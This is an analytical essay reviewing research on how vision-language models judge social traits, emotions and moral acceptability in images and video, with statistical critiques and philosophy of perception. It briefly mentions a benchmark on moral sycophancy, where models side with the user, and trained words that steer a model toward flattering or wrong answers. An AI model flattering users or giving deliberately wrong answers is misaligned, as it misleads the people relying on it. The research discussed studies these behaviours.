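In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a vision-language model's social judgments with people's. They used 234 clips, mainly from mainstream Hollywood films and about ten seconds long on average, and took two still frames from each to get 468 images. The 138 features to be rated ranged from sitting and crying to being compliant or morally righteous. Each of the 2,254 human participants rated only six to eight features, on a slider from "not at all" to "very much", and the team collected ten ratings of every feature for every image and clip. Two features, coughing or sneezing and vomiting or urinating, never appeared, which left 136.

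Despite the paper's title, its main results are for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The team asked it to rate all the features of an image at once, repeated this five times, and averaged the answers. The model could not take video directly, so for each clip it received eight frames and a transcript of the speech. It refused all five times to rate 17 images and six clips, mostly ones that showed sex.

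The team then computed a correlation for each feature and averaged over features:

| What was correlated | Images | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the average of ten people | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One person with the average of the others | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Five people with five other people | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The model's ratings matched the average human rating better than a single person's did for 130 of the 136 features in images and 116 in clips. The model seems to do as well as groups of five people for images and slightly worse for clips. But this comparison favors the model, because its ratings were compared with the average of ten people, while each group of five was compared with another group of five, whose average is noisier and so harder to match.

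We can estimate a fairer figure with the Spearman–Brown formula, which extends from two halves to any number of raters. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For images, R₅ = 0.75, which gives ρ = 0.375 and R₁₀ ≈ 0.86. The average of five people should then correlate with the average of ten others at about √(0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 0.80. The same calculation for clips gives about 0.85. The model's 0.74 is below both. The average of about three people for images, or two for clips, would do as well as the model. These estimates are rough because they treat averages over 136 features as if they described a single feature, but "about as good as the average of two or three people" still describes the result better than "about as good as five".

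Part of the model's lead over individual people comes from averaging out its own random variation. Santavirta and colleagues found that averaging over several runs raised the model's agreement with people, but a single person's rating is not averaged in this way.

Agreement across features ranged from 0.41 for being compliant to 0.95 for lying down in images, and from 0.27 for ignoring someone to 0.93 for crying in clips. The model generally did worse on features that people also disagreed about, such as being submissive or superficial. Physical aggression was an exception, because a single person tracked the average human rating better than the model did in both images and clips. The model's average agreement over all features is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recognise a threatening man.

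### What that agreement could come from

Santavirta and colleagues also compared how the features vary together. In people's ratings, images that score high on one pleasant feature tend to score high on others. The 136 features form 9,180 pairs, each with a correlation across images. The model's correlations matched the human ones at 0.89 for images and 0.87 for clips.

This seems to show that the model organises social scenes as people do, but much of the match could come from knowing what words mean. Suppose a program picked a random pleasantness score for each image, then set the other features to suit, with "friendly" high and "hostile" low whenever pleasantness was high. Its ratings would be useless, but the correlations between features would look quite human. GPT-4.1 gave all its ratings in a single reply, so it could have made them consistent in this way. The people couldn't, since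 nobody rated more than eight features. The model's agreement with people on individual features shows that it wasn't rating at random, but the similar structure adds less evidence than the high correlations suggest. Asking about one feature per request would be a better test.

The choice of films raises a different problem, because a model that recognises a film may use the plot in its ratings, such as the fact that the smiling man in the frame is the murderer. Some of the human raters will have known the plot too, which would increase the agreement further. Researchers could film new scenes with unknown actors, or ask the model to name each film and check whether its ratings are worse for the ones it can't name.

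Some of the model's agreement with people on the clips may come from the dialogue. Giving the model the transcript without the frames would test this. Speech can't explain the whole result, because the model agreed with people equally well on the still images, which came without a transcript. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, which probably explains why the model did considerably worse than a single person on yelling and whispering. Eight frames can also easily miss a brief action such as a punch. Santavirta and colleagues suspect that content filters affected the ratings of some violent and sexual scenes.

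Finally, the team used both sets of ratings to model the brain activity of 97 people who had watched film clips in a scanner. The maps of which areas respond to social features were nearly the same whichever ratings they used (correlation 0.95). This is useful to neuroscientists because GPT-4.1's ratings cost about $100 and the human ones over $10,000. The team points out that the result doesn't mean the model works like those brain areas. Similar ratings will produce similar maps, wherever the ratings came from. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 can predict people's social ratings, but much weaker evidence about how it does so.

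### Valence and dominance in faces

Psychologists often summarise first impressions of faces with two dimensions, valence (roughly, how trustworthy a face looks) and dominance (how powerful it looks). Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, tested whether ratings made by three models from 2024 have the same structure. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each rated photographs of 60 men and 60 women for 13 traits.

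The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of traits that account for the most variation between faces. A trait's loading measures how strongly it is associated with a component. The result counted as a replication if trustworthiness loaded above 0.7 and dominance below 0.5 on the first component, and the reverse held on the second. All three models passed. For Claude, trustworthiness loaded at 0.87 on the first component and dominance at 0.87 on the second.

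Gürkan and colleagues also compared the models with people from 11 world regions, using the loadings of all 13 traits. If a<sub>t</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> are the loadings of trait t for a model and a region, the congruence is

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2 \sum_t b_t^2}}$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two lists. For the first component it was 0.97 or 0.98 in every region. For the second it was between 0.65 and 0.79, which the team classes as "not similar", also in every region. So the models passed the test for dominance, which checks only two traits, although their second component resembled nobody's when all 13 traits counted. The paper's conclusion that the models closely mirror both dimensions is too generous.

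These figures also look odd. Claude and Gemini have identical values in all 22 comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo differs from them in only two, by 0.01. Yet the models' loadings differ noticeably, with dominance loading on the first component at 0.39 for Gemini and 0.12 for GPT-4 Turbo. Someone should check the calculation before anyone relies on it.

Even if the figures are right, they only show which traits go together. A model could have the right components and still rate the wrong faces as trustworthy, as in the example of the program that picks pleasantness at random.

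### Changing one thing about a face

Suppose CLIP matches "a friendly person" more closely to photographs of young people than to photographs of old people. CLIP may associate youth with friendliness, or the young people may have been smiling more. Existing photographs can't easily separate these explanations, because age is correlated with expression, lighting, clothes and much else. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) therefore used 18,000 synthetic faces in which age, gender, race, smiling, lighting and pose varied independently.

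They took words for traits such as warmth and competence from social psychology and measured how well each face matched each word. For a face with image vector i, the score for "friendly" is in essence

$$\Delta = \cos(i, t_{\text{friendly}}) - \cos(i, t_{\text{neutral}})$$

where the two texts are "a photo of a friendly person" and "a photo of a person". The subtraction matters because some groups already matched the neutral text better than others. Asian women matched it best and Black men worst, so without the subtraction almost any trait would have seemed to fit Asian women better.

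Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. But when the lighting changed, scores for positive and negative words rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.93. If a face becomes a better match for both "friendly" and "unfriendly", CLIP hasn't come to represent it as friendlier. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that lighting and pose affect how easily a face can be interpreted. Researchers should therefore always test both a word and its opposite.

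In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) matched faces with texts of the form "an honest person from Jordan", varying the trait and the country. For Middle Eastern faces, one model, BLIP-2, chose Jordan 98.6 per cent of the time for "honest" and 98.4 per cent of the time for "dangerous". It seems that the trait word made hardly any difference and the model was matching faces to a country. Someone who saw only the result for "dangerous" might have concluded instead that the model had a stereotype of Jordanians as dangerous.

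Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, edited faces to test which visible cues change the answers of six open vision-language models. They generated 500 faces with neutral expressions, then changed one thing at a time, such as glasses, a beard, a tattoo or clothing. The models chose one word from each of 25 pairs, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". To cancel out a preference for the first option or a particular wording, they asked each question 12 times, using four orderings and three random seeds. If φ is the share of favourable answers, the effect of an edit is φ(edited) − φ(original). For example, an edit that raises the number of favourable answers from 6 to 9 out of 12 has an effect of +0.25.

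About 15 of the 34 edits accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the total effect. Clothes mattered most, with a larger effect from worn or distressed clothing than from formal clothing. The average effect was +0.244 for stylish against unstylish and +0.114 for wealthy against poor, but close to zero for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. Kolli and colleagues conclude that models rely on appearance mainly for traits that people conventionally associate with appearance.

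For trustworthiness, that conclusion goes beyond the evidence. None of the edits changed the person's expression, and smiling was one of the strongest influences on CLIP's judgements in the other study. A model might also call almost everyone trustworthy, in which case no edit could raise the score and only a strong one would lower it. Before concluding that a judgement doesn't depend on appearance, we need to see that at least some change to the face affects it.

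The clothing edits also changed the framing, because the team had to replace the head-and-shoulders portrait with a full-body one to show an outfit. Averages can also hide opposite effects. Multiple piercings shifted the answers by −0.023 for men and +0.011 for women, so the combined average was close to zero.

Controlled edits show what causes an answer to change, which ordinary photographs rarely do, but they don't show whether the change is a mistake. People may also think that a man in torn clothes is poorer, and they may usually be right. The study checked that the edits looked realistic but didn't collect people's impressions of the edited faces, so it doesn't show whether the models respond more strongly than people do. The image generator can also make changes nobody requested, such as adding a slight frown whenever someone asks for a tattoo, and these could affect the answer. Hausladen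 and colleagues found small differences in brightness between races in the synthetic faces they used, even though the creators of the images had checked them for unintended changes.

Some of these associations can be traced to training data. Girrbach and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images used to train versions of CLIP. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related text more often than expected. A linear fit to how often men and women appeared with various terms predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in the trained models. A face's match with "criminal" may therefore mostly reflect what people write near pictures of similar faces, in which case the score doesn't even predict what a careful rater would say about this person.

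### Emotion in context

A man with his mouth wide open and his eyes shut might be elated or distraught, and we often need to see his surroundings to tell which. Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026), in *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, built a model for such cases. One network processes a crop of the person, and a CLIP encoder processes the whole picture. The model combines their outputs into a vector and uses it to predict which of 26 emotion labels annotators gave the person in photographs from the EMOTIC dataset.

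Each label is scored by average precision, which ranks people by how strongly the program predicts the label and measures how well the ranking places those who have it near the top. Average precision was 88.5 per cent for engagement and 80.3 for happiness, but 10.4 for fear and 3.7 for embarrassment. These figures exaggerate the differences in the program's ability, because a random ranking's score is about equal to the proportion of people who have the label. A rare emotion therefore has a much lower baseline than engagement.

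A model can also use context as a shortcut. It may learn to associate hospitals with sadness and then label a new father in a maternity ward as sad. Abbas and colleagues tested simplified versions of two methods for reducing this bias, and neither improved the overall score. But the training and test pictures both came from EMOTIC. If patients in EMOTIC are usually sad, a model that stops relying on the hospital will score lower on this test even if it has become better at recognizing people's emotions.

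A more informative test would use photographs that each show two people with different emotions. The CLIP encoder receives the same whole picture for both people, so only the crops could lead to different answers. If one of two people at a funeral is smirking and the model labels both happy, it has probably detected the smirk and attributed it to both. Researchers could also paste the same person into pictures of a hospital and a playground.

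Whatever the test, the labels describe apparent emotion, because nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt. If the model misses grief that the annotators also missed, that doesn't count as an error, though it would if the claim were that the model detects sadness. The same problem arose for the emotion neurons in CLIP, which respond to signs of an emotion whether or not anyone in the picture has it.

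### What two people are doing to each other

Helping, comforting and threatening are relations between people, so a model can't detect them by examining each person separately. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) tested whether video models group social scenes as people do. They used 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. In each trial, participants saw three clips and chose the odd one out, paying attention to what the people were doing. From 49,484 such choices by 245 participants, the researchers estimated how similar people found each pair of clips.

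They then compared these human similarities with the similarities between the models' activations on 50 held-out clips. The score was the squared rank correlation, and its noise ceiling was 0.213 because the human similarities were quite uncertain.

| Source of the similarities | Score |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (small version) before training on human choices | 0.058 |
| Best video model without such training | 0.124 |
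| Language model given only captions of the clips | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (small version) after training on human choices | 0.165 |
| V-JEPA 2 after training on human choices | 0.172 |

Garcia and Isik emphasise that no vision model did as well as the captions. But the gap between 0.134 and 0.124 is small, and there were only 368 trials for the 50 test clips. A caption such as "a woman comforts a crying child" also states what the interaction is, so the language model receives the result of someone else's perception, and the comparison isn't quite between language and vision.

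The researchers adjusted fewer than 2 per cent of each model's parameters to make its similarities match people's choices. When they trained on similarities between captions instead, the score reached only 0.123, so people's choices seem to contain information about the clips that the captions leave out. Training on people's choices also made it easier to read from the activations how pleasant, intense and dominant an interaction was, although nobody had supplied labels for these properties. People probably group clips partly by how pleasant they are, so their choices carried the labels indirectly.

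These results don't support attributing social content to the original V-JEPA models, whose similarities matched people's poorly. The retrained models were rewarded for tracking social similarity, which is a reason to say that their states have that function. But "similarity" here means what a particular group finds similar. The participants were recruited through a US university and had an average age of 19.5.

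Even in these clips, clothes, faces and furniture can give clues about the interaction. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) removes such clues by using animations of simple moving shapes, so a model that recognises a threat between two circles can't be relying on a knife or a hood. People still readily see one shape as helping another or getting in its way. A planning program generated the movements, so each shape had a definite goal, and a researcher can compare the model's answer with that goal as well as with people's impressions. Garcia and Isik report that their retrained models generalised to abstract interactions of this general kind without further training, which is better evidence of sensitivity to relations than the score on ordinary clips.

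### Moral judgements of images

Most tests of moral judgement show a model a picture and ask whether what is happening is wrong. *REVAL* (2025) gives results for 26 models on one such test. Guessing between the two answers would score about 50 per cent. The 24 smaller or older models scored between 48 and 59 per cent, GPT-4o scored 71 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 73. All of these models are now well out of date, so the figures mainly show that a model could describe pictures competently yet barely beat chance at this task.

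A higher score would not show what the model based its verdict on. It might judge any scene with a knife in it to be wrong. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and Jin, 2026) addresses this by pairing each image with several possible actions, 21,977 in all for 8,444 images. People rated how acceptable each action would be on a five-point scale. For example, a picture of a man with a knife might come with "he hands it to the cook" and "he hides it in his coat". A model that reacts only to the knife will rate the two actions alike, because the picture is the same.

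Even when people's average ratings of two actions differed by at least a point, the models ordered them correctly only 53 to 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. All the models scored high on NDCG, a standard ranking score, but with few items to rank, NDCG can be high even for a wrong order. A common version counts the rating in first position fully and divides the second by log₂3 ≈ 1.58. If people rate two actions 4 and 3, the correct order gives 4 + 3/1.58 ≈ 5.9 and the wrong order gives 3 + 4/1.58 ≈ 5.5, so a model that reverses them still scores about 0.94 out of 1.

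To show that a model uses the picture, a test needs to pair the same action with different pictures, such as "he hides it in his coat" with a knife and with a birthday present. If the test only pairs one picture with several actions, the model could judge the descriptions alone. Park and colleagues also recorded whether people based their judgement on the text, the image or both, and checked whether the model's stated reasons cited the same source. This check is useful, although a model's explanation may not describe what determined its answer.

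Stability is another requirement. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) changes the input in ways that leave the moral situation the same, so any change in the verdict indicates instability. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) examines models' tendency to side with the user, mainly with pictures without captions, so that the model can't take its verdict from the text. Both tests are worth running, but a model that judged every picture morally wrong would pass both, so stability only counts in a model's favour if its verdicts also change when the morally relevant facts change.

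Developers can train an encoder directly on moral categories. *MoralCLIP* (2025) does this with pictures that people had rated for properties such as harm and fairness. This gives stronger evidence that the encoder's vectors represent these properties, because it was trained to represent them. The vectors still represent what those raters considered harmful or unfair.

### Whether people perceive value

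Someone might object that nobody, human or machine, perceives that a scene is threatening or a painting graceful. Stokes, in *Rich Perceptual Content and Aesthetic Properties*, defends the view that people sometimes do. He notes that we talk as if aesthetic properties were there to be seen ("look how balanced this is"), and sets out three reasons for doubt:

- Perception represents only low-level properties such as colour and shape, and we judge the rest.
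- Perception is supposed to report what is really there, and there may be no aesthetic properties independent of minds.
- Aesthetic responses differ so much between people that they look like reports of pleasure instead of descriptions of an object.

Stokes replies mainly to the first, starting from a thought experiment by Kendall Walton. Most people find Picasso's *Guernica* violent and dynamic. Walton imagines a society whose artists make "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's painting but with surfaces that bulge out from the wall in various ways. A visitor who spent a morning among these and then saw the flat original might find the same colours and shapes cold or serene.

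A defender of the thin view can reply, as with Siegel's pine trees, that only the visitor's judgement has changed, because perception is fast and much the same in everyone, whereas finding *Guernica* serene depends on having spent the morning with guernicas. Stokes thinks the case is better explained by a change in the visual experience itself, much as an ambiguous drawing looks different when we see it first as one thing and then as another, though its lines stay the same. The example may not settle the question, because comparison can also shift plain judgements, as it did with the crime reports.

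*How Emotionally Valenced Properties Inform Perceptual Content*, a conference abstract from 2026, looks for evidence in the brain instead.

*How Emotionally Valenced Properties Inform Perceptual Content* gives the example of a man in a balaclava running towards you, who produces a stronger reaction than a robin flying past, including in brain areas that process sensory information. The paper also raises the objection that shape, speed and light could explain the difference. A running man is also much bigger than a robin. A fairer comparison would use two runners who match in size, speed and clothing, only one of whom is a threat. The activity in sensory areas might also come from signals sent back by emotional areas, in which case it could be a result of the evaluation.

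Some philosophers think that emotions are perceptions of value. On this view, fear presents something as dangerous, much as vision presents something as round. The view is attractive mainly because fear, like an optical illusion, can persist despite a contrary judgement. Someone standing on a glass floor may be afraid even though they are sure it will hold. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni agree that emotions are evaluations but deny that danger is part of what fear represents. For them, to fear a dog is to feel one's body getting ready to flee or fend it off, and this attitude is correct if the dog is dangerous. The evaluation is therefore part of the attitude, and the content may include only the dog and what it is doing.

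### What carries over to a model without feelings or interests

The *Guernica* example applies to neural networks no better than the tests of adaptation did. An ordinary encoder would produce the same vector for the painting even after processing a thousand guernicas. A vision-language model might rate the painting as less violent after seeing a series of guernicas in the same prompt, but the comparison could be affecting the model's judgement rather than its perception.

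The doubt about mind-independent properties is less of a problem for models than it may seem. Even if nothing is beautiful in itself, a state can be accurate or inaccurate about whether something is "beautiful to most of these raters". Variation between people is then a reason to name the group. A model could represent this property without having any taste, just as the paediatrician can recognise a scary mask without being scared.

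The theories of emotion apply less well to models. If perceiving danger through fear requires a feeling, a model without feelings doesn't perceive danger in that way. If it requires a body getting ready to act, a model that only answers questions doesn't qualify either, though a robot that backs away from a raised knife has something that plays part of that role. Neither theory rules out a state that represents danger without emotion. "Threatening" usually means threatening to somebody, who need not be the model. A model can represent that the man endangers the child next to him even though nothing in the picture could harm the model.

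The claim that a model evaluates the scene is the hardest to support. One test is to ask "Is this wrong?" and "Would most people say this is wrong?" in separate conversations. If the answers always match, we have no reason from them to attribute anything beyond predicting majority opinion, though a person with conventional opinions would also give matching answers. If they differ in a consistent way, the model is applying some standard other than its estimate of majority opinion. A researcher could then look for a direction in the activations that changes the first answer but not the second, and check whether it also affects what the model recommends doing about the scene.

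A developer might still have produced such a standard by training the model never to call strangers threatening. The two answers would then differ consistently, and the direction might exist, but it could encode a rule about polite replies rather than anything about the man or the knife. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher needs pictures for which a polite answer would differ from one based on danger, such as one of a man who is plainly about to stab someone.

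## How far the results depend on a list of names

A researcher who finds a "threat" direction will check whether it encodes knives, frowns, raised arms or a rule about polite replies only if they think of each possibility. A longer list of names might therefore lead to a different result. How much this matters depends on what the researcher claims.

| Claim about a state | What the researcher has to name | What would count against it |
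|---|---|---|
| It represents threat | Threat and its likely confounds | A confound that nobody had listed explains the results |
| It represents threat and not knives | Threat, knives and any other relevant rivals | The state is high for harmless people with knives |
| It does not represent threat | Threat | A better test finds it |
| Threat is all it represents | Everything the state might represent | The state turns out to represent anything else |

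A researcher can deny that a layer represents threat using only the name "threat", without listing everything else the layer represents. Finding an adequate test is harder, because a failed linear probe isn't enough to show that the layer doesn't represent threat.

A claim that the state does represent threat needs a longer list of names, because the state's correlation with threat could come from anything that often accompanies threat. The claim can be reasonable even if the list is incomplete. A doctor can diagnose measles after ruling out a few similar illnesses, but may have to change the diagnosis when somebody describes a new disease with the same spots.

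The claim that a model responds to threat and not to knives is often the most useful one in practice. To learn whether a security camera will raise the alarm about cooks, one needs photographs that separate threat from knives. The camera's model may also respond to forty other things, but these matter only if they could explain why it reacts to the lunging man and not to the cook, as a raised arm could.

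The claim that threat is all it represents is much harder to support, because checking a list of properties can't show that the list is complete. A partial check is to predict the activations from the listed properties. Kutluozen and colleagues did this with the positions of drawn figures, which left most of the variation in the activations unexplained. Even perfect prediction wouldn't settle the question, because the pixel values alone would also predict the activations perfectly.

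### Where the names come in

A researcher using a probe chooses the names first. If the researcher labels photographs for threat, the probe measures how well those labels match a layer's activations. It can't show that "raised arm" would have matched them better.

Unit labelling methods start from a unit's activations and then assign a name, either by picking a word from a list or by generating a phrase with another model. A captioning model can produce far more labels than Network Dissection has on its list, but they still tend to resemble the captions people write for pictures, which rarely mention details such as the angle between a forearm and the edge of a table.

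A researcher can begin an intervention without naming any properties, by copying a whole activation from the network's run on one photograph into its run on another and seeing that the answer changes. But to say what the result shows, the researcher must name how the photographs differ. Choosing controls also requires naming the other properties to check.

When a study uses rating scales, the list of names supplies the questionnaire's items, and leaving one out can distort the ratings on the others. Suppose the questionnaire includes "hostile" but not "in pain". A model that detects a man's grimace may be able to report it only by rating him as more hostile, and the researcher may conclude that the model mistakes pain for hostility.

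With free description, the model generates its own words instead of choosing from the researcher's list. But researchers usually reintroduce a list when they sort a thousand descriptions into categories to count them. The model's vocabulary also limits what it can describe.

### A label that changes with the vocabulary

Suppose a unit exceeds its threshold on 48 of 200 pictures. The numbers are invented:

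| Pictures | Number | Number that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gripping a knife | 30 | 27 |
| Knife lying on a table | 10 | 1 |
| Hand gripping another thin object, such as a pen | 20 | 16 |
| Hand that is empty or holding something thick | 60 | 3 |
| No hand and no knife | 80 | 1 |

A labelling method scores each name by intersection over union, here counting pictures instead of pixels. Its vocabulary includes "knife" and "hand":

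- knife: 28 ÷ (40 + 48 − 28) = 0.47
- hand: 46 ÷ (110 + 48 − 46) = 0.41

The method labels the unit "knife." Adding "hand gripping a thin object" to the vocabulary changes the label, although the network and its activations stay the same, because the new name scores 43 ÷ (50 + 48 − 43) = 0.78.

The low score of 0.47 was a sign that "knife" left a lot unexplained. But a high score can also depend on a name missing from the list. If the collection had no pictures of knives on tables or of hands gripping pens, 31 pictures would activate the unit. "Knife" and "hand gripping a thin object" would then apply to the same 30 pictures, and both would score 27 ÷ (30 + 31 − 27) = 0.79. Adding names to the list helps only if the collection includes pictures that fit one name but not another.

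Names at different levels of generality cause the same trouble. In a collection where every dog is a poodle, "poodle" and "dog" always tie. *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (Müller, 2005) discusses a version of this question for human vision. Jerry Fodor suggested that the visual system delivers "basic categories" such as dog, the most general categories whose members still look alike. Hilary Putnam replied that the structure of the visual system sets no clear limit on which concepts we can apply by looking. Müller asks why the output should be "dog" rather than "poodle", or even "my king is in check". A network's training may favour one level. An encoder that learned to tell breeds apart would distinguish poodles from terriers, but a list with no name more specific than "dog" would hide this.

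### What 138 probes leave unexamined

The film study by Santavirta and colleagues started with 138 social features. Suppose a researcher trained a linear probe for each feature on an encoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. Each probe measures the activation along one direction, so together the probes cover at most 138 of the 1,024 independent directions. They cover fewer if some of their directions are combinations of others. For example, if the probe for "hostile" were the probe for "friendly" with its signs reversed, it would add no new direction.

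That leaves at least 1,024 − 138 = 886 independent directions at right angles to every probe. If an activation changes only along those, none of the 138 predictions changes. The toy layer shows this on a small scale. Its single probe had the direction d = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and gave the man with the knife, (2, 1, 3), a score of 3.0. These activations get the same score:

- (7, 1, 3), because 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0
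- (2, 1.8, 2.4), because 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.0

The probe can't distinguish the three, although the next layer might treat them quite differently.

The calculation shows that success with 138 probes doesn't indicate whether the list is complete. It doesn't show that the researcher has missed 87 per cent of what the encoder represents, because a direction isn't the same thing as a content, and many of the 886 may hardly vary from one photograph to the next. Even 1,024 probes wouldn't guarantee a complete list, because the directions for different properties can overlap.

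### The case for inventing words

So far, improving the list has meant adding more familiar words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this won't be enough. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. They expect even concepts that seem shared to differ on closer inspection.

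The paper's examples of machine concepts come from board games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. The paper suggests that the move was based on some general pattern that people had not thought of. In chess, researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn a machine's concept even when it is new to them.

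Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining a new word for such a concept. If a unit responds to something like happiness, calling its concept "happiness" encourages us to assume that it matches ours. Calling it "happiness<sub>M</sub>", with M for machine, helps us remember that it probably doesn't. A good new word should be general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and possible to combine with ordinary language.

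Researchers can't test a claim that uses the new label until someone explains, or teaches by examples, when the label applies. If "the state represents happiness<sub>M</sub>" means only that the state represents whatever it represents, the claim can't be false. Suppose people could learn from one set of pictures to sort new ones into happiness<sub>M</sub> and the rest. If their sorting predicted the unit's activations, using the label would be justified even without a definition.

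### Replies to three objections

One objection to coining new words is that we can describe a new concept with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but say it could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", we would have to explain houses every time we mentioned one, and could hardly form words like "houseboat".

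This reply is right about convenience, but it gives up the strong claim in the paper's title. An attribution of content must state what would count as an error, and a clumsy paragraph can do that. "Hand gripping a thin object" uses only existing words, and it was good enough to correct the label "knife". The stronger reason to worry about descriptions is that we may settle on a phrase that fits most of the activations and wrongly think it fits them all.

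Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they grow. The paper argues in reply that people can't follow why tiny changes to an input sometimes change a model's answer completely, and that machines that outperform people will probably move further away from us. But better performance doesn't by itself imply different concepts. A calculator outperforms people at arithmetic without using an unfamiliar concept of seven. Still, Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate vision networks diverge from people, which is evidence against automatic convergence. They could reduce this divergence by training, so neither convergence nor divergence is inevitable.

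The remaining objection is that an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits, with the function of each, would explain everything. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that anyone could make such a map for a large model. They add that scientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand it satisfactorily. The comparison is weak, because the map in the objection includes the function of each part and a wiring diagram doesn't. Such a map would provide the complete list that the claim "threat is all it represents" requires. But an entry like "Feature 40,217 does this" is of little use until we can say what "this" is, and to say that we again have to choose a name.

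### What happened when researchers taught models new words

To add a word, the team gives a language model a new token and trains only that token's vector, using examples of responses that do and don't fit the intended meaning. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

The 2025 position paper tried this with Google's Gemma. One new word was meant to make answers more varied, and was tested by having the model guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Without it, Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7 and had only about a 20 per cent chance of success after 100 guesses. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied far more. Another word stood for what Gemma rates as a good response, and was learned from the responses it had scored highest and lowest. When asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma produced ones it scored at 3.8 on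 average, against 3.2 when asked for the opposite. This second word was the paper's one attempt to learn a concept from a model, and the researchers could still describe much of the result in ordinary words, since the good response was effusive and the bad one was a refusal.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared new words with descriptions. They taught Gemma-3-4B seven new words, each for a kind of answer. They then asked Gemma about each word, both for synonyms and in a questionnaire, and another model condensed the questionnaire answers into a long description. Finally, they put the description or a synonym into the prompt in place of the new word. The score is

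$$\frac{x-\text{base}}{\text{target}-\text{base}}$$

where x is the result with the word or description, "base" is Gemma's normal result and "target" is the average of the training examples. For one-sentence answers, the base was 42.9 sentences and the target 1.2, so a score of 98 per cent means answers of about two sentences.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
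|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Single synonyms did badly, which is a good reason to distrust any labelling method that allows only one word. Long descriptions did nearly as well as new words, and their whole deficit comes from the row for answers full of "like". Over the other six rows, descriptions average 92 per cent and new words 90.

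Even that failure came from the description the models produced, not from a limit of English. "Use the word 'like' a lot" describes the behaviour perfectly well, and the team had created the training answers for all seven words by giving a language model instructions in English. So these experiments show that a new word can express a concept, but they don't test whether some concepts are difficult or impossible to describe.

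A harder case in the same paper comes closer. The new word "likely" stood for responses to which Google's Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the new word and 28 per cent with five examples in the prompt instead. This property is hard to recognise by reading the responses, but the test compared the word with examples, not with a description.

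Gemma had learned a new word that meant a one-sentence answer and, oddly, offered "lack" as a synonym for it. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash had not learned the new word, but its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. In automatic unit labelling, a word could likewise work as a label for two models but mislead the person who reads it.

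All these experiments used text. In a similar experiment for vision, researchers could train a new word on photographs that do and don't activate a particular unit, then test whether a vision-language model applies the word correctly to new photographs. Even if the model did, people would still have to learn what the word means.

### Shades that nobody has named

Philosophers have a related debate about whether people can see more than they have concepts for. Block counts Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke among those who think perception doesn't depend on concepts, and John McDowell among their opponents.

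Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Someone comparing two grey knife blades may see that one is slightly bluer but have no concept for either shade more precise than "grey". If the experience represents the exact shades, it represents something that person has no concept for. Peacocke made similar points about shapes and distances.

McDowell replies that a person looking at the blade can think of it as having "that shade". This concept is exactly as fine as the perception, because the sample itself fixes which shade the concept refers to. Critics object that to have a concept, one must be able to use it again, and people often can't tell the shade from its close neighbours once the sample is gone. McDowell requires only that the ability last a short time. A stronger objection is that the person must already see the shade to single it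 out as "that" one, so perception seems to explain the concept rather than the other way round.

Block also thinks perception is nonconceptual and supports this with evidence about infants, who perceive colours in categories but don't normally use colour concepts. He adds that a perception and a thought can have the same or similar content while being different kinds of state, so "nonconceptual" doesn't name a special kind of content. If so, a researcher may be able to state what a creature perceives even when the creature couldn't have a thought with that content.

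Attributing content to a network depends mainly on which descriptions the researcher has. We can say that a network's activation represents a shade even if the network has no concept of that shade. We don't need an everyday name for the shade either, because we can give its red, green and blue values or point to a sample. Similarly, a researcher can describe a degree of threat between "tense" and "menacing" as "about as threatening as the man in this photograph".

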